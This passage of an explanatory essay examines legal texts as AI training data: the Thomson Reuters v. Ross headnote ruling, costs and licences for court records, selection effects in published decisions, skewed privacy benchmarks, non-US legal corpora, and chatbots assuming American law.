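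The judges were harder on Ross than Bibas had been about the amount taken. Ross said it had taken 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed, since the opinions were available. It also noted that Ross's staff had tried to get into Westlaw by using other people's credentials or hiding where they worked, which counted against the company to whatever extent good faith still matters.

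In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to authors' work, objected to the outcome and faulted the court's treatment of merger and fair use. The merger objection is strongest for short statements of settled law. There are few accurate ways to say that a contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and a careful editor will probably use the court's wording.

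### What the ruling does not settle

Brinsa points out that the court expressly left open whether a headnote that copies a judge's sentence word for word has copyright. None of the 2,243 headnotes did so. The court therefore did not adopt the sculptor comparison in its broadest form. It also did not rule on Westlaw's Key Number System, the numbered index under which editors file each headnote, because Ross had not argued the point in its briefs. A jury may still have to decide which headnotes' copyrights had expired.

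The larger gap concerns generative AI. Both courts stressed that Ross's tool did not generate text of its own, and Bibas noted that only non-generative AI was before him. A language model trained on headnotes might produce its own summaries of the law, and its developer could argue that this is a new purpose. In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted similar arguments in suits by authors against Anthropic and Meta, although one judge thought better evidence of lost sales could change the result.

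Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the rights-holders' view that the Third Circuit's reasoning will carry over to generative AI. Lawyers expected early tests of it in pending cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The outcome would probably depend largely on the product. A legal research chatbot sold to law firms closely resembles Ross. A general assistant trained on headnotes to learn ordinary standards of conduct competes with Westlaw much less directly, but its developer would still have to explain why the free opinions were not enough.

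### Fees, licences and download limits

Legal text that is free to copy can still be expensive to collect. The US federal courts put their filings on PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records), and since 2012 they have charged ten cents a page, up to three dollars for most documents. Opinions are free, but briefs, complaints and most other filings are not, so a million twenty-page briefs would cost a developer two million dollars. Judges can waive the fees for individual researchers, who then need the court's permission to share the files. Three non-profits sued over the charges, and a federal appeals court held in 2020 that the judiciary had spent some of the money on things Congress had not authorised. The government later settled for $125 million, without abolishing the fee.

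In 2008 the courts tried offering PACER free in seventeen libraries. The programmer Aaron Swartz wrote a script that downloaded nearly 20 million pages through one of them, and the courts ended the trial. Free Law Project now collects documents more slowly, through a browser extension called RECAP that copies each document a user buys on PACER into a public archive. The archive therefore has the most documents from cases that people have paid to read, such as famous lawsuits, and few from routine ones. Henderson and colleagues took Pile of Law's court filings from this archive.

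Contracts can restrict the copying of text that copyright leaves free. Until 2024, a contract limited access to Harvard's scans of American court decisions. Ravel Law, a start-up that LexisNexis later bought, had paid for the scanning in return for several years of commercial rights. Ordinary visitors could download only 500 decisions a day, except from states such as Illinois and Arkansas that already published their official decisions online. Downloading the whole collection at that rate would have taken over thirty-six years. Westlaw's terms of service also restrict what subscribers can do with court opinions, which is one reason developers cannot simply collect them there.

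In Canada the main free source of case law is CanLII, a non-profit funded by the country's law societies. In November 2024 it sued Caseway, a Vancouver company with an AI legal research tool, alleging that Caseway had copied about 3.5 million documents in breach of CanLII's terms and copyright. Caseway replied that court decisions are public. CanLII based its claim on its work collecting, indexing and enhancing the decisions, not on having written them. In this respect its claim resembles Westlaw's.

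In *CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), Canada's Supreme Court held that publishers own the copyright in their headnotes but not in the judges' reasons. Thomson, which later became Thomson Reuters, was one of the plaintiffs. The court also held that a law library could photocopy both for lawyers' research, under an exception called fair dealing. The library made single copies on request, so the ruling only weakly supports copying millions of documents into a training set.

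Britain's National Archives opened its judgment service, Find Case Law, in April 2022. Its standard licence lets people copy and republish judgments, even commercially, but does not cover bulk analysis by computer. Anyone who wants to do such analysis, including to train a model, has to apply for a separate licence and explain the project. Applying is free. The arrangement gives officials some say over uses that could harm the people named in judgments, but it makes a British corpus harder to share than an American one.

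Most European countries exclude official legal texts from copyright. Germany's copyright act exempts statutes, court decisions and headnotes written by the court, so a German developer can lawfully copy the court's own summary of its decision. Copyright still protects headnotes written by a private publisher's editors. EU law also gives a separate right to anyone who invests substantially in building a database, even from material that nobody owns, though public bodies may not use this right to block the reuse of their open data.

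A 2019 EU directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Research organisations may mine any work they can lawfully access. Companies may do the same unless the owner has reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. A European publisher can therefore keep its headnotes out of commercial training sets by opting out, whereas an American publisher has to convince a court that the copying is not fair use.

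### Decisions without their notes

Suppose a court rules for the patient in the hospital case and the opinion runs to thirty pages. Westlaw's editors might write a dozen headnotes. One would state that a hospital is liable when a clerk reveals a diagnosis to an employer without authorisation, and link to the supporting passage. Others would cover filing deadlines and evidence. A developer who takes the same opinion from an open dataset gets only the text, without headnotes or citator flags, and the sentence about the clerk looks much like the sentences about deadlines.

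Losing the headnotes matters more for fine-tuning, where they are almost ready-made training examples, than for pretraining, which uses the whole text anyway. Ross wanted them for a similar reason.

Free substitutes include the summary that a court official writes for each full US Supreme Court decision and the annotations that legislators commission, which *Georgia* put outside copyright. Judges also describe older decisions in brackets when they cite them, typically with the word "holding" and a clause on what the court decided. Free Law Project extracts these descriptions from the opinions it collects. A ruling from last month or from an obscure court may have no description because judges may not have cited it yet.

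Developers can also have a language model write headnotes from the free opinions, much as Bibas suggested that Ross could have commissioned its own questions. These notes would contain no Westlaw wording, but they could misstate the holding. The developer would still need a citator to find which decisions have been overruled. Nobody owns facts such as *Payne* overruling *Booth*, but finding them all means searching millions of pages.

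Thomson Reuters has the opinions, the headnotes and a citator in one place, so it does not need a substitute for them. It has already used its headnotes to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search tool within Westlaw.

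## Which disputes end up in published decisions

McAlister found in *Missing Decisions* (2021) that in most of the regional circuits of the US federal appeals courts, at least a quarter of the rulings that judges report making on the merits never reach Westlaw or its main rival, Lexis. Courts mark most of their appeal rulings "unpublished", which means they do not bind later courts, though lawyers have been free to cite them since 2007. Legal scholars had widely assumed that the databases held nearly all of these unpublished rulings.

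Most disputes end before they reach an appeals court. Wrongs drop out at every stage between the event and the published opinion, often for reasons connected with the facts, such as the strength of the evidence. As a result, published cases differ systematically from those that dropped out, a distortion called a selection effect.

### From the wrong to the published opinion

The patient whose diagnosis the hospital clerk gave away has to find out about it and then complain. HIPAA complaints go to HHS, which by late 2024 had received more than 370,000 and had ended about 150 of them with a settlement payment or a fine. A lawsuit under state law usually requires a lawyer, and most people never sue. Fewer than one in ten American victims of medical malpractice take legal action. Low-income Americans get no legal help, or too little, with about 92% of their civil legal problems, according to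 a figure cited in *The Law and NLP* (Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues, 2023).

Many people who sue later settle. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or lower elsewhere. The American rate is much lower than older work assumed from the fact that only about 1% of cases go to trial. Judges also end many cases without a trial, for example by summary judgment, a ruling for one side when the important facts are not in dispute.

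Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, drew a random sample of 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 states. Plaintiffs won 22% and lost 44%, and 34% settled. The researchers counted a case as settled only if the record identified a settlement, and they counted procedural dismissals as losses, so some of the losses may be private settlements. Guilty pleas similarly end criminal cases without a trial. About 90% of federal criminal defendants plead guilty and roughly 2% go to trial.

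According to *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2012), federal trial judges decide most cases without a written opinion. For *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), Siegelman and Donohue searched Lexis for all 4,310 job-discrimination cases filed in the federal court in Chicago between mid-1972 and the end of 1986, and found opinions for 867 of them (20.1%). They estimated that out of every 100 cases filed, judges decided 40 to 60, wrote an opinion in about 35, and sent 12 to 22 of those opinions for publication, and that Lexis published nearly all the opinions it received.

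The share of cases that produced an opinion varied by court and by year. In samples from seven federal districts, about 30% of job-discrimination cases in Manhattan produced an opinion, compared with 5.5% in Atlanta and New Orleans. Manhattan handled 22.4% of the civil cases that the seven courts closed but produced 38.5% of the opinions, so a corpus built from those opinions would overstate how much of American litigation happens in New York. The share of cases with an opinion rose from 6% of those filed in 1974 to 27% of those filed in 1986.

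Finally, few losers appeal. Parties appealed about 11% of the federal civil cases that closed between 1988 and 2000, and about 21% of those that ended in a clear win or loss. In common-law countries, the rulings that bind other courts are made on appeal, so the most legally important decisions come from a very small fraction of disputes.

### Why some disputes never settle

Settlement removes more lawsuits than any other stage, so it matters which lawsuits settle. The standard account, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) by the lawyer George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein, assumes that each side compares what it expects from a trial with what it could get by settling.

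Suppose the patient is suing the hospital for $100,000 (J). A trial would cost the two sides $40,000 in total (C) and a settlement $10,000 (S), with each side paying half. The patient puts the chance of winning (Pp) at 70%. A trial is then worth $70,000 minus $20,000 in costs, or $50,000, to the patient. Since settling costs the patient $5,000, the lowest acceptable offer is $55,000.

The hospital makes its own estimate of the patient's chance of winning (Pd). If its estimate is 50%, it expects a trial to cost 70,000 (50,000 in damages and 20,000 in legal costs). Settling would cost it 5,000 on top of the payment, so it will pay the patient up to 65,000. Any payment between 55,000 and 65,000 suits both sides. If its estimate is only 30%, it will pay no more than 45,000, which is less than the patient will accept, so the case goes to trial.

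In general, there is no deal when the patient's minimum exceeds the hospital's maximum:

Pp × J − Cp + Sp > Pd × J + Cd − Sd

Here Cp and Cd are the two sides' trial costs, and Sp and Sd are their settlement costs. Moving the costs to one side gives the condition for a trial:

(Pp − Pd) × J > C − S

With these numbers, settling saves 30,000 on a claim of 100,000, so the two estimates must differ by more than 0.3 for the case to go to trial. The formula does not include the strength of the case. Two sides who agree on the patient's chance of winning will settle whether it is 95% or 5%, though the sum will be much higher at 95%.

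Priest and Klein then explained where the disagreement comes from. They placed every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Each side knows where the standard lies but judges the case's position with some random error. Suppose the patient's lawyer thinks the case sits exactly on the standard, which gives the patient a 50% chance of winning. The hospital's lawyer places it one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) further in the hospital's favour, which gives the patient a 16% chance. The gap of 34 points is enough for a trial in the example above.

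If both estimates move two standard deviations in the hospital's favour, the lawyers disagree about the facts as much as before, but they now put the plaintiff's chance of winning at about 2% and 0.1%, and the case settles. Flagrant violations settle for the same reason. Only disputes near the standard are likely to produce a large gap between the two sides' predictions, so trials consist mostly of close cases, and plaintiffs win roughly half of them. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the win rate approaches 50% as their estimates become more accurate, regardless of how many of the original disputes involved a violation.

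### A thousand disclosures

A hypothetical example shows how this could affect a dataset. Suppose that 1,000 patients complain that hospitals disclosed their medical details, and that 950 of the disclosures broke the law. Of these, 900 are obvious violations, because the clerk named the diagnosis and the patient had signed nothing. A court would recognise the other 50 as violations only after some argument, perhaps about an ambiguous admission form. The remaining 50 of the 1,000 disclosures were lawful, but only just.

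Suppose 1,000 patients bring claims, and 900 of the claims involve obvious violations and settle. The other 100 are close and go to judgment, where the patients win 50 and lose 50. A model trained only on those judgments would put the chance of a violation at 50%, when the true figure across all 1,000 cases is 95%.

The same 100 judgments could come from hospitals that almost always obey the law. If the 900 obvious cases were all lawful disclosures, those patients would drop their claims or settle for very little, and the published record would look the same in both situations.

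For some purposes the hundred judgments are the most useful ones, since they show where the boundary lies. Siegelman and Donohue give the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that a job requirement that looks neutral can be discriminatory if it disqualifies a disproportionate number of Black applicants. They observe that if Willie Griggs had settled with the company, the justices might never have considered a case like it. But a model also has to learn that a clerk must not read out a diagnosis to any employer who phones. Nobody litigates that for long, so the clearest part of the norm would appear in the fewest judgments.

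### How well the model has held up

Klerman and Lee reviewed forty years of tests and conclude that Priest and Klein were right on the central point, that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample. Their strongest evidence comes from studies that also examined settled cases. In the study they consider perhaps the best test, experts read the claim files of medical malpractice cases and judged whether the doctor had made an error. Of the claims judged to involve an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others.

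Klerman found the opposite pattern in private criminal prosecutions in thirteenth-century England. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even when the two sides had already settled, so we know how the settled cases would have ended. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37% in the settled ones. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found almost no difference between settlements and what plaintiffs could expect at trial. Selection is therefore common, but a developer can't assume it always distorts the record in the same direction.

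The prediction of a 50% win rate has done much worse. Nearly every study that looked for it found a different figure. Among the cases Lera and colleagues examined that ended in a win or a loss, plaintiffs won only a third. The best support comes from the economist Joel Waldfogel. His paper *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995) reports win rates close to 50% where few cases went to trial, and well away from 50% where many did. The model implies roughly this pattern, because a low trial rate suggests that the two sides predict outcomes accurately. Priest and Klein had taken the settlement rate to be about 99%, so they thought real litigation was very close to the limit at which the model predicts a 50% win rate.

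The model also makes the doubtful assumption that the two sides are equally well informed, when the hospital can ask its clerk what happened. In later models that allow for unequal information, defendants who know they are at fault accept settlement offers, so those who go to trial are disproportionately the ones who did nothing wrong. Plaintiffs then win less often at trial than they would if every dispute were tried. The malpractice results fit this account.

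The model also assumes that the parties will find a deal whenever one exists, but real negotiators often fail to. The parties may also have different amounts at stake. A hospital that loses may face a hundred similar claims, so it has a reason to settle its weak cases and fight its strong ones. Who is suing matters as well. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) used data on more than 200,000 federal civil cases and reports that individual plaintiffs went to trial more often than other plaintiffs and won less often.

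Lera and colleagues estimated from the court record how uncertain each case's outcome was at each stage, and found that the clearest cases settled least often. About a quarter of them settled, compared with more than half of the moderately clear cases and about a third of the most uncertain. Some very clear cases may end in court because the defendant never responds or the judge throws out a hopeless claim. Lera and colleagues acknowledge that part of the pattern follows from how they measured uncertainty. Still, it suggests that some obvious cases do appear in court records, probably as brief orders and default judgments that few datasets include. Long cases were also harder to predict from the first filing onwards. Since long cases generate more documents, a corpus measured in words will probably overrepresent hard cases.

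In *The Selection of Employment Discrimination Disputes for Litigation* (1995), Siegelman and Donohue found evidence against another of Priest and Klein's claims, that selection is so strong that win rates reveal nothing about the law or the quality of the cases. People who lose their jobs in a recession have trouble finding another, so they are more likely to sue over weak claims. If Priest and Klein were right, this would not change the win rate, but plaintiffs won less often in cases filed during recessions. Klerman and Lee argue more generally in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that win rates carry some information because selection is only partial.

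Gelbach (2016) considers that view too optimistic. Lahav and Siegelman (2019) studied a decade-long fall in plaintiffs' win rates in federal courts. They attribute perhaps 60% of the fall to a change in the kinds of cases people filed, and could not explain the rest. They also note that plaintiffs can start winning more often even as the law moves against them. A model that treats a rising win rate as a sign of a stricter norm could therefore learn the reverse of what happened.

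### What selection does to AI datasets

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivaCI-Bench*, assembled a large set of privacy scenarios and labelled each as permitted by a law, prohibited by it, or outside its scope. They built the set on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, in which a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. The laws are HIPAA, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU AI Act. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, used these scenarios to train models, and list the counts for each law. (Their printed totals for permitted and prohibited cases are slightly too high, apparently because they still include 69 American Civil Liberties Union cases that they did not use.)

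| Law | Permitted | Prohibited | Not applicable | Accuracy if a model always gives the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 675 | 2,462 | none | 78% |
| HIPAA | 86 | 19 | 106 | 50% |
| EU AI Act | 1,029 | 971 | 1,000 | 34% |

All 2,462 prohibited GDPR items are real cases, which Li and colleagues gathered from open databases and enforcement-tracking websites. The 675 permitted items are all either companies' privacy policies or invented vignettes. Enforcement trackers list fines, so a company that an authority investigated and cleared is unlikely to appear in one.

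The HIPAA cases lean the other way, with more than four permitted disclosures for every prohibited one. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so judges probably encounter the Privacy Rule mostly as a side issue, for example when one party to a lawsuit wants medical records and the other objects that HIPAA forbids releasing them. The rule allows many such disclosures. HHS resolves most complaints about violations without a court decision. The difference between the two sets of cases therefore probably depends more on who brings them, and where, than on how well European companies and American hospitals behave.

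Li and colleagues split each law into separate provisions and counted 146 in the GDPR that allow a flow of information and 30 that forbid one. The proportions are nearly reversed in the GDPR cases, so a model trained only on those cases would learn to treat most flows of information as forbidden.

The imbalance also makes scores hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, before training it on these cases, and it scored 88% on the GDPR cases and 77% on the HIPAA cases. But always answering "prohibited" would score about 78% on the GDPR cases, so the model beat that approach by only about 10 points there, compared with about 26 on the HIPAA cases. Li and colleagues break down their results by type of answer only for the AI Act, so they don't show how often models wrongly judge a lawful use of data to be prohibited under the GDPR.

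Supreme Court cases have a similar problem. In recent decades, the Court has reversed the lower court in about 63% of the cases it decided. It takes only about one in a hundred of the cases it is asked to hear, and it tends to choose those where the justices suspect a mistake. Ordinary appeals courts affirm most of the decisions they review, so a model that learned about appeals from Supreme Court cases would predict far too many reversals.

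In France, judges rule on roughly 100,000 child custody cases a year. For *The Judge Variable* (2025), Zambrano collected 10,528 appeal decisions from 2007 to 2017, about 1% of the total. The appeals judges placed the child with the mother in 67% of the rulings used and ordered shared residence in about 10%. Parents who agreed on an arrangement or accepted the first judge's ruling are not in the data, so the decisions are a poor guide to what French parents or judges generally consider best for a child. They may be a good guide to how judges handle the most bitter disputes. Zambrano warns that the database is incomplete but sees no sign that the gaps are systematic.

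### China's judgments website

Litigants do most of the selecting in those examples, but in China court officials do much of it. A Supreme People's Court rule that took effect in January 2014 required courts to post their judgments on a national website, China Judgments Online. The exceptions included cases involving state secrets, personal privacy, or crimes by minors, and disputes that the parties had resolved through mediation. A 2016 revision added divorces and disputes over children to the exceptions, so researchers could not build an equivalent of the French custody dataset from later postings.

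The site grew to more than 100 million documents and became the main source for Chinese legal datasets, but it was never complete. Early estimates suggested that courts were posting only around half of their decisions, and the share varied widely between regions.

From 2021, researchers noticed that judgments were disappearing from the site, including death-penalty cases and prosecutions over political speech. Courts also posted fewer documents, adding roughly five million in 2023, well under half the number for 2020. At the end of 2023 it emerged that the Supreme People's Court was setting up a national database on its internal network, for court staff only. The court said it would keep publishing judgments. In February 2024 it opened another database to the public, containing a few thousand cases that officials had selected to guide judges.

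Copies of Chinese judgments downloaded in 2020 and 2024 would therefore differ, even for the same courts. The earlier copy may be the only one that still includes the withdrawn cases. A model trained on the later copy would learn from fewer disputes between citizens and the state, and nothing in the remaining documents would show that any were missing.

### Correcting the record

One remedy is to collect cases when people file them, whether or not they lead to an opinion. Lera and colleagues did this with 835,190 complaints, motions, orders and other documents. Their data include settlement as a separate outcome, and their model forecasts outcomes using only documents filed before the case ended. It predicted the right outcome 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing a settlement.

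Such records have a serious gap for learning norms, though, because a complaint gives only one side's story and a settlement does not establish who was right. Someone would have to read the file and decide, as the experts did in the malpractice study, but court files seldom contain everything those experts saw. PACER also charges fees, and the free archive of federal filings is incomplete. Disputes that never reached a court do not appear in these records.

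Developers can also reweight the opinions they already have, giving more weight to kinds that are less likely to be published. If 30% of Manhattan's discrimination cases produce an opinion and 5.5% of Atlanta's do, each Manhattan opinion stands for about three cases and each Atlanta opinion for about eighteen. Reweighting would correct much of the geographical skew, but only where someone has measured the publication rates, and it can't restore a kind of case that never produces an opinion.

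In the example of the thousand disclosures, a developer who somehow knew the true figures could count each of the 50 judgments against hospitals nineteen times to reach the correct total of 950 violations. But all of them would be borderline cases about ambiguous forms, and the model would still have no example of a clerk who simply told the employer.

The remaining option is to add the lawful and easy cases that courts rarely see. Li and colleagues did this for the GDPR, but their permitted and prohibited items are different kinds of document. A model could score well by telling privacy policies from accounts of enforcement actions, without weighing the facts. The AI Act had no cases yet, so they used 3,000 combinations of answers to an online compliance questionnaire and had GPT-4o write a short scenario for each. This gave them nearly equal numbers of each outcome.

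The scenarios were less convincing than real cases. Li and colleagues found that they lacked narrative coherence and used abstract terms such as "operator" for people. One small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, recognised fewer than 8% of the permitted uses and classed about four-fifths of all the scenarios as outside the Act's scope, when only a third were. A balanced dataset can therefore still be hard to learn from, or differ from the cases a model will meet in use.

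A better design would probably change one fact at a time, so that the lawful and unlawful versions read alike. The Privacy Rule and HHS's guidance already establish which version is lawful. In one pair, the clerk would give the employer either the patient's floor number or the diagnosis. In another, either the sister who manages the patient's medicines or the employer would learn about them. Hospital switchboards handle such calls every day, but few would lead to a lawsuit.

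## Other legal systems and languages

The Privacy Rule does not apply in France, but a hospital clerk in Lyon who told an employer a patient's diagnosis would break the French penal code's rule on professional secrecy. The offence carries up to a year in prison, and the patient could also claim damages. French and American law both forbid this disclosure, but they record the norm in different kinds of text, so training a model only on American opinions would teach it little about the French version.

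### One sentence or many decisions

Under article 1240 of the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault harms another person must repair the damage. The article is one sentence long and has kept almost the same wording since 1804. A claimant has to prove fault, damage and a causal link between them, and can use the article against, for example, a careless skier or a dishonest business rival.

English law has no equivalent sentence, so lawyers piece together the tort of negligence from decisions. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack that caught fire and burned down a neighbour's cottages. He said he had used his best judgement, but the court held him to what a prudent person would have done. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that, she said, contained a dead snail. Her friend had bought the drink, so the woman had no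 contract to sue on. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people who consume its products. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the same court held that a company's auditors owed no such duty to an investor who had relied on their report.

Article 1240 states a principle without examples, so a model that learns from *Vaughan* instead has to work out which features of the case matter, such as the warnings the farmer ignored or how close the cottages were. If its corpus lacks *Caparo*, it may learn too broad a duty of care.

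Civil-law and common-law systems overlap. The French code doesn't define fault, so French judges have worked out its meaning over two centuries, though their decisions don't formally bind later courts. California, a common-law state, has had a general rule on carelessness in its Civil Code since 1872, and its courts still settle the limits case by case. Statutes also cover many everyday problems in common-law countries. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on 100 problems about housing, work, family and crime, each set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked for a law that applied. The chatbots named a statute, code or regulation 88.5% of the time and a court decision 1.4% of the time, although the request for "a law" may have encouraged this.

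Courts also differ in how much they explain. Savelka, Westermann and colleagues (2021), in *Lex Rosetta*, collected 807 decisions from seven countries and labelled each sentence by its role. Dividing their counts of reasoning sentences by the number of decisions gives these averages:

| Decisions | Sentences of reasoning per decision |
|---|---|
| US federal trial courts (employment) | 158 |
| Canada | 72 |
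| Germany | 64 |
| Poland | 58 |
| Czech Republic | 54 |
| US Department of Labor | 44 |
| Italy (stalking cases) | 19 |
| France (Cour de cassation) | 6 |

The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, traditionally wrote each judgment as one long sentence, and the researchers counted each stretch between semicolons separately. These judgments would give a model many outcomes to train on but few reasons for them. French lawyers find much of the reasoning in professors' commentaries, which are in copyright. Germany, Poland and the Czech Republic are also civil-law countries, but their courts write explanations nearly as long as those of Canadian courts. National habits therefore matter as much as the family of legal systems, and so does the choice of cases, since the American employment rulings are unusually long.

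### Data beyond American English

*MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023) is the main open collection that goes beyond English, with 689GB of text in 24 languages from 17 jurisdictions. Pile of Law supplies 292GB, or 42%. Another 179GB comes from the European Union's legal database, 112GB from national courts, legislatures and similar sources, and 106GB from a general crawl of the web. English accounts for more than half the words. Case law makes up more than half the text and contracts less than a tenth. Court decisions often outnumber legislation even in civil-law countries, as in the Swiss part.

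To find legal pages in the web crawl, Niklaus and colleagues searched for citations such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8". About one page in a thousand qualified. They checked the filter by reading 20 selected pages in each of five languages. At first only 20% of the English pages were legal text, but this rose to 85% after they refined the search. The method favours text by people who cite provisions, so it would probably miss a plain-language page about what a landlord may do.

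American text makes up about half of the collection, so the researchers oversampled languages with less text when they trained multilingual models. They also trained a separate model for each language. Some languages had so little text that their models went through the same documents several times during training. Even so, 21 of the 24 models beat the general multilingual model they started from.

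All 24 are languages of the European Union, which leaves out Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Smaller datasets fill some of the gaps, mostly for predicting how courts will rule:

- **Switzerland.** A set of 85,000 Federal Supreme Court cases records whether each appeal succeeded. Roughly 50,000 are in German, 31,000 in French and 4,000 in Italian. One court applied one body of federal law in all of them, so researchers can study the effect of language while the law stays the same.
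- **China.** CAIL2018, built for a national competition, has more than 2.6 million criminal cases, taken from published judgments before courts began to withdraw them. Each comes with the facts, the charge, the articles of the criminal code that the court applied, and the sentence. Chinese judges cite articles by number, so software can extract these labels. Chinese courts acquit fewer than one defendant in a thousand, however, so a model trained on the set would see almost no lawful conduct.
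- **India.** One widely used set has about 35,000 Supreme Court cases, all in English. Many lower courts work in other languages, and a separate Hindi collection holds some 900,000 documents from district courts in Uttar Pradesh.
- **The Arab world.** A 2025 benchmark uses about 13,000 Saudi commercial cases.
- **Latin America.** Brazil has the most data, including a set from the highest court of the state of Alagoas that records the outcome and whether the judges were unanimous.
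- **Africa.** The free archives SAFLII and AfricanLII publish judgments from many countries, largely in English, but few people have turned them into training sets.

Datasets limited to one court or one type of dispute cover little of the rest of a country's law. Commercial judgments from Riyadh, for example, contain hardly anything about marriage or neighbours.

### Customary and religious law

South Africa's constitution requires courts to apply customary law where it is relevant, but much of that law is unwritten and exists in community practice. In *Bhe v. Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004), two young sisters stood to lose their late father's home because the recorded custom gave it to his nearest male relative. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down and warned that the official version of custom, found in statutes and textbooks, could differ from what communities did. A South African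 corpus would therefore contain the old written rule and the judgment against it, but little evidence of the living practice.

Religious law, by contrast, has an enormous written record, but legal datasets mostly leave it out. Until Saudi Arabia's first general civil code took effect in December 2023, its judges settled most civil disputes by drawing on centuries of Islamic scholarship. A model trained only on those judgments would lack the texts the judges relied on. Those texts also conflict with one another, because Islam has several schools of jurisprudence. A filter that searches for citations like "Art. 5" would find little of either tradition.

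### Carrying learning across borders

Savelka and colleagues tested whether a model trained on one country's decisions would work on another's. They used software that converts sentences in 93 languages into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They then trained a small network on one set of decisions to label each sentence as background, reasoning or outcome, and tested it on the other seven.

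Networks trained on one set of decisions and tested on another beat random guessing in 54 of 56 pairings. A network trained on Canadian decisions scored 0.88 out of 1 on those of the US Department of Labor. One trained on German decisions scored only 0.29 on French ones, below the 0.33 for guessing. German and Polish courts state the outcome first, while the others put it at the end, and the network had learned to rely on position. A network trained on seven sets and tested on the eighth did at least as well as the best single-country model in seven of eight cases, because it had seen both arrangements.

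Indian judgments proved harder in a companion experiment. In *Cross-Domain Generalization and Knowledge Transfer in Transformers Trained on Legal Data*, Šavelka, Westermann and Benyekhlef (2021) trained models to spot sentences that state facts. A model trained on American veterans' appeals scored 0.44 on 50 Indian Supreme Court opinions, while one trained on the Indian opinions scored 0.59. In both experiments the models learned to recognise parts of a judgment, and a model can find the paragraph where a French court states its ruling without knowing what French law requires.

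Taiwan borrowed much of its legal system from Germany, so in a Taiwanese experiment, *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) trained a model on legal texts from both countries. They started with an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had extra training in Taiwan's Chinese. They continued its pretraining on 112GB of Taiwanese law, 41GB of German legal text from MultiLegalPile and 10GB of other material, which included Buddhist scriptures because Chinese legal prose resembles classical Chinese. Then they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions and answer legal questions.

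The training produced small gains on two of three tests. On 662 four-option questions from Taiwan's bar and judicial exams, the score rose from 24.9% to at most 28.6%, while guessing would score 25%. On 242 questions from a law journal, the score did not improve. On 1,854 disputed points that Taiwanese judges had debated at a symposium, the share of correct conclusions rose from 51.4% to 53.5%. Meta's ordinary Llama 3 chat model of the same size, without this training, scored 38.8% on the exam questions.

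Chen and colleagues did not train a version without the German text, so it is unclear whether that text helped. The result does suggest that training on a lot of local law does little for a small model that is already weak at answering questions.

### Whose law a model assumes

Most people who ask a chatbot about their rights do not name a country. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts that also named no country, such as "legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. They gave the prompts to four American and three Chinese models under three sets of instructions. One person read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's rules each assumed. A second reader agreed on 83% of a sample of 150.

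When the instructions demanded a single answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts assumed China's. Models from Chinese companies also followed the language of the prompt, choosing American rules for 81% of English prompts. Without added instructions, the models were less likely to assume one country's rules in English than in Chinese. In English, the American models used US rules in 29% of replies, compared several countries in 35%, and kept to general principles in another 35%. In Chinese, they assumed China's rules in 43% of replies. A Chinese speaker who lives in Canada could easily get an answer about the wrong country.

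Prompting a model in another language does not remove the American influence on its answers. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages about facts that vary by place, including dates, measurements and laws such as the legal drinking age. Some countries share the American answer (Indonesia's drinking age is also 21), so the researchers calculated that it should appear in 26% of replies to the non-English questions. The American answer appeared in 50% of them.

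This seems to conflict with Wang and Suresh, who found that almost no Chinese prompts led to American rules. The difference probably comes from the scoring. Wang and Suresh recorded the main country in each answer, whereas Mor-Lan and colleagues counted the American answer wherever it appeared. The American answer appeared alongside a correct local one in 17.5% of replies and replaced the local answer in 6.5%.

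Instruction-tuned models showed a stronger American bias than their base models. Among countries that share a language, the models favoured large ones, so France did better than Haiti or Mali. In English they favoured the United States over Australia and New Zealand, which also have common law. The default therefore looks more American than common-law, although neither experiment was designed to separate the two.

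Naming the place helps only if the model knows the law there. Curran and colleagues had lawyers check the laws the chatbots cited, and found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The chatbots did better on Australian federal law than on state law. There were errors in 39% of the answers that cited the federal Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the New South Wales tenancy act. The models date from late 2024, and newer ones probably do better.

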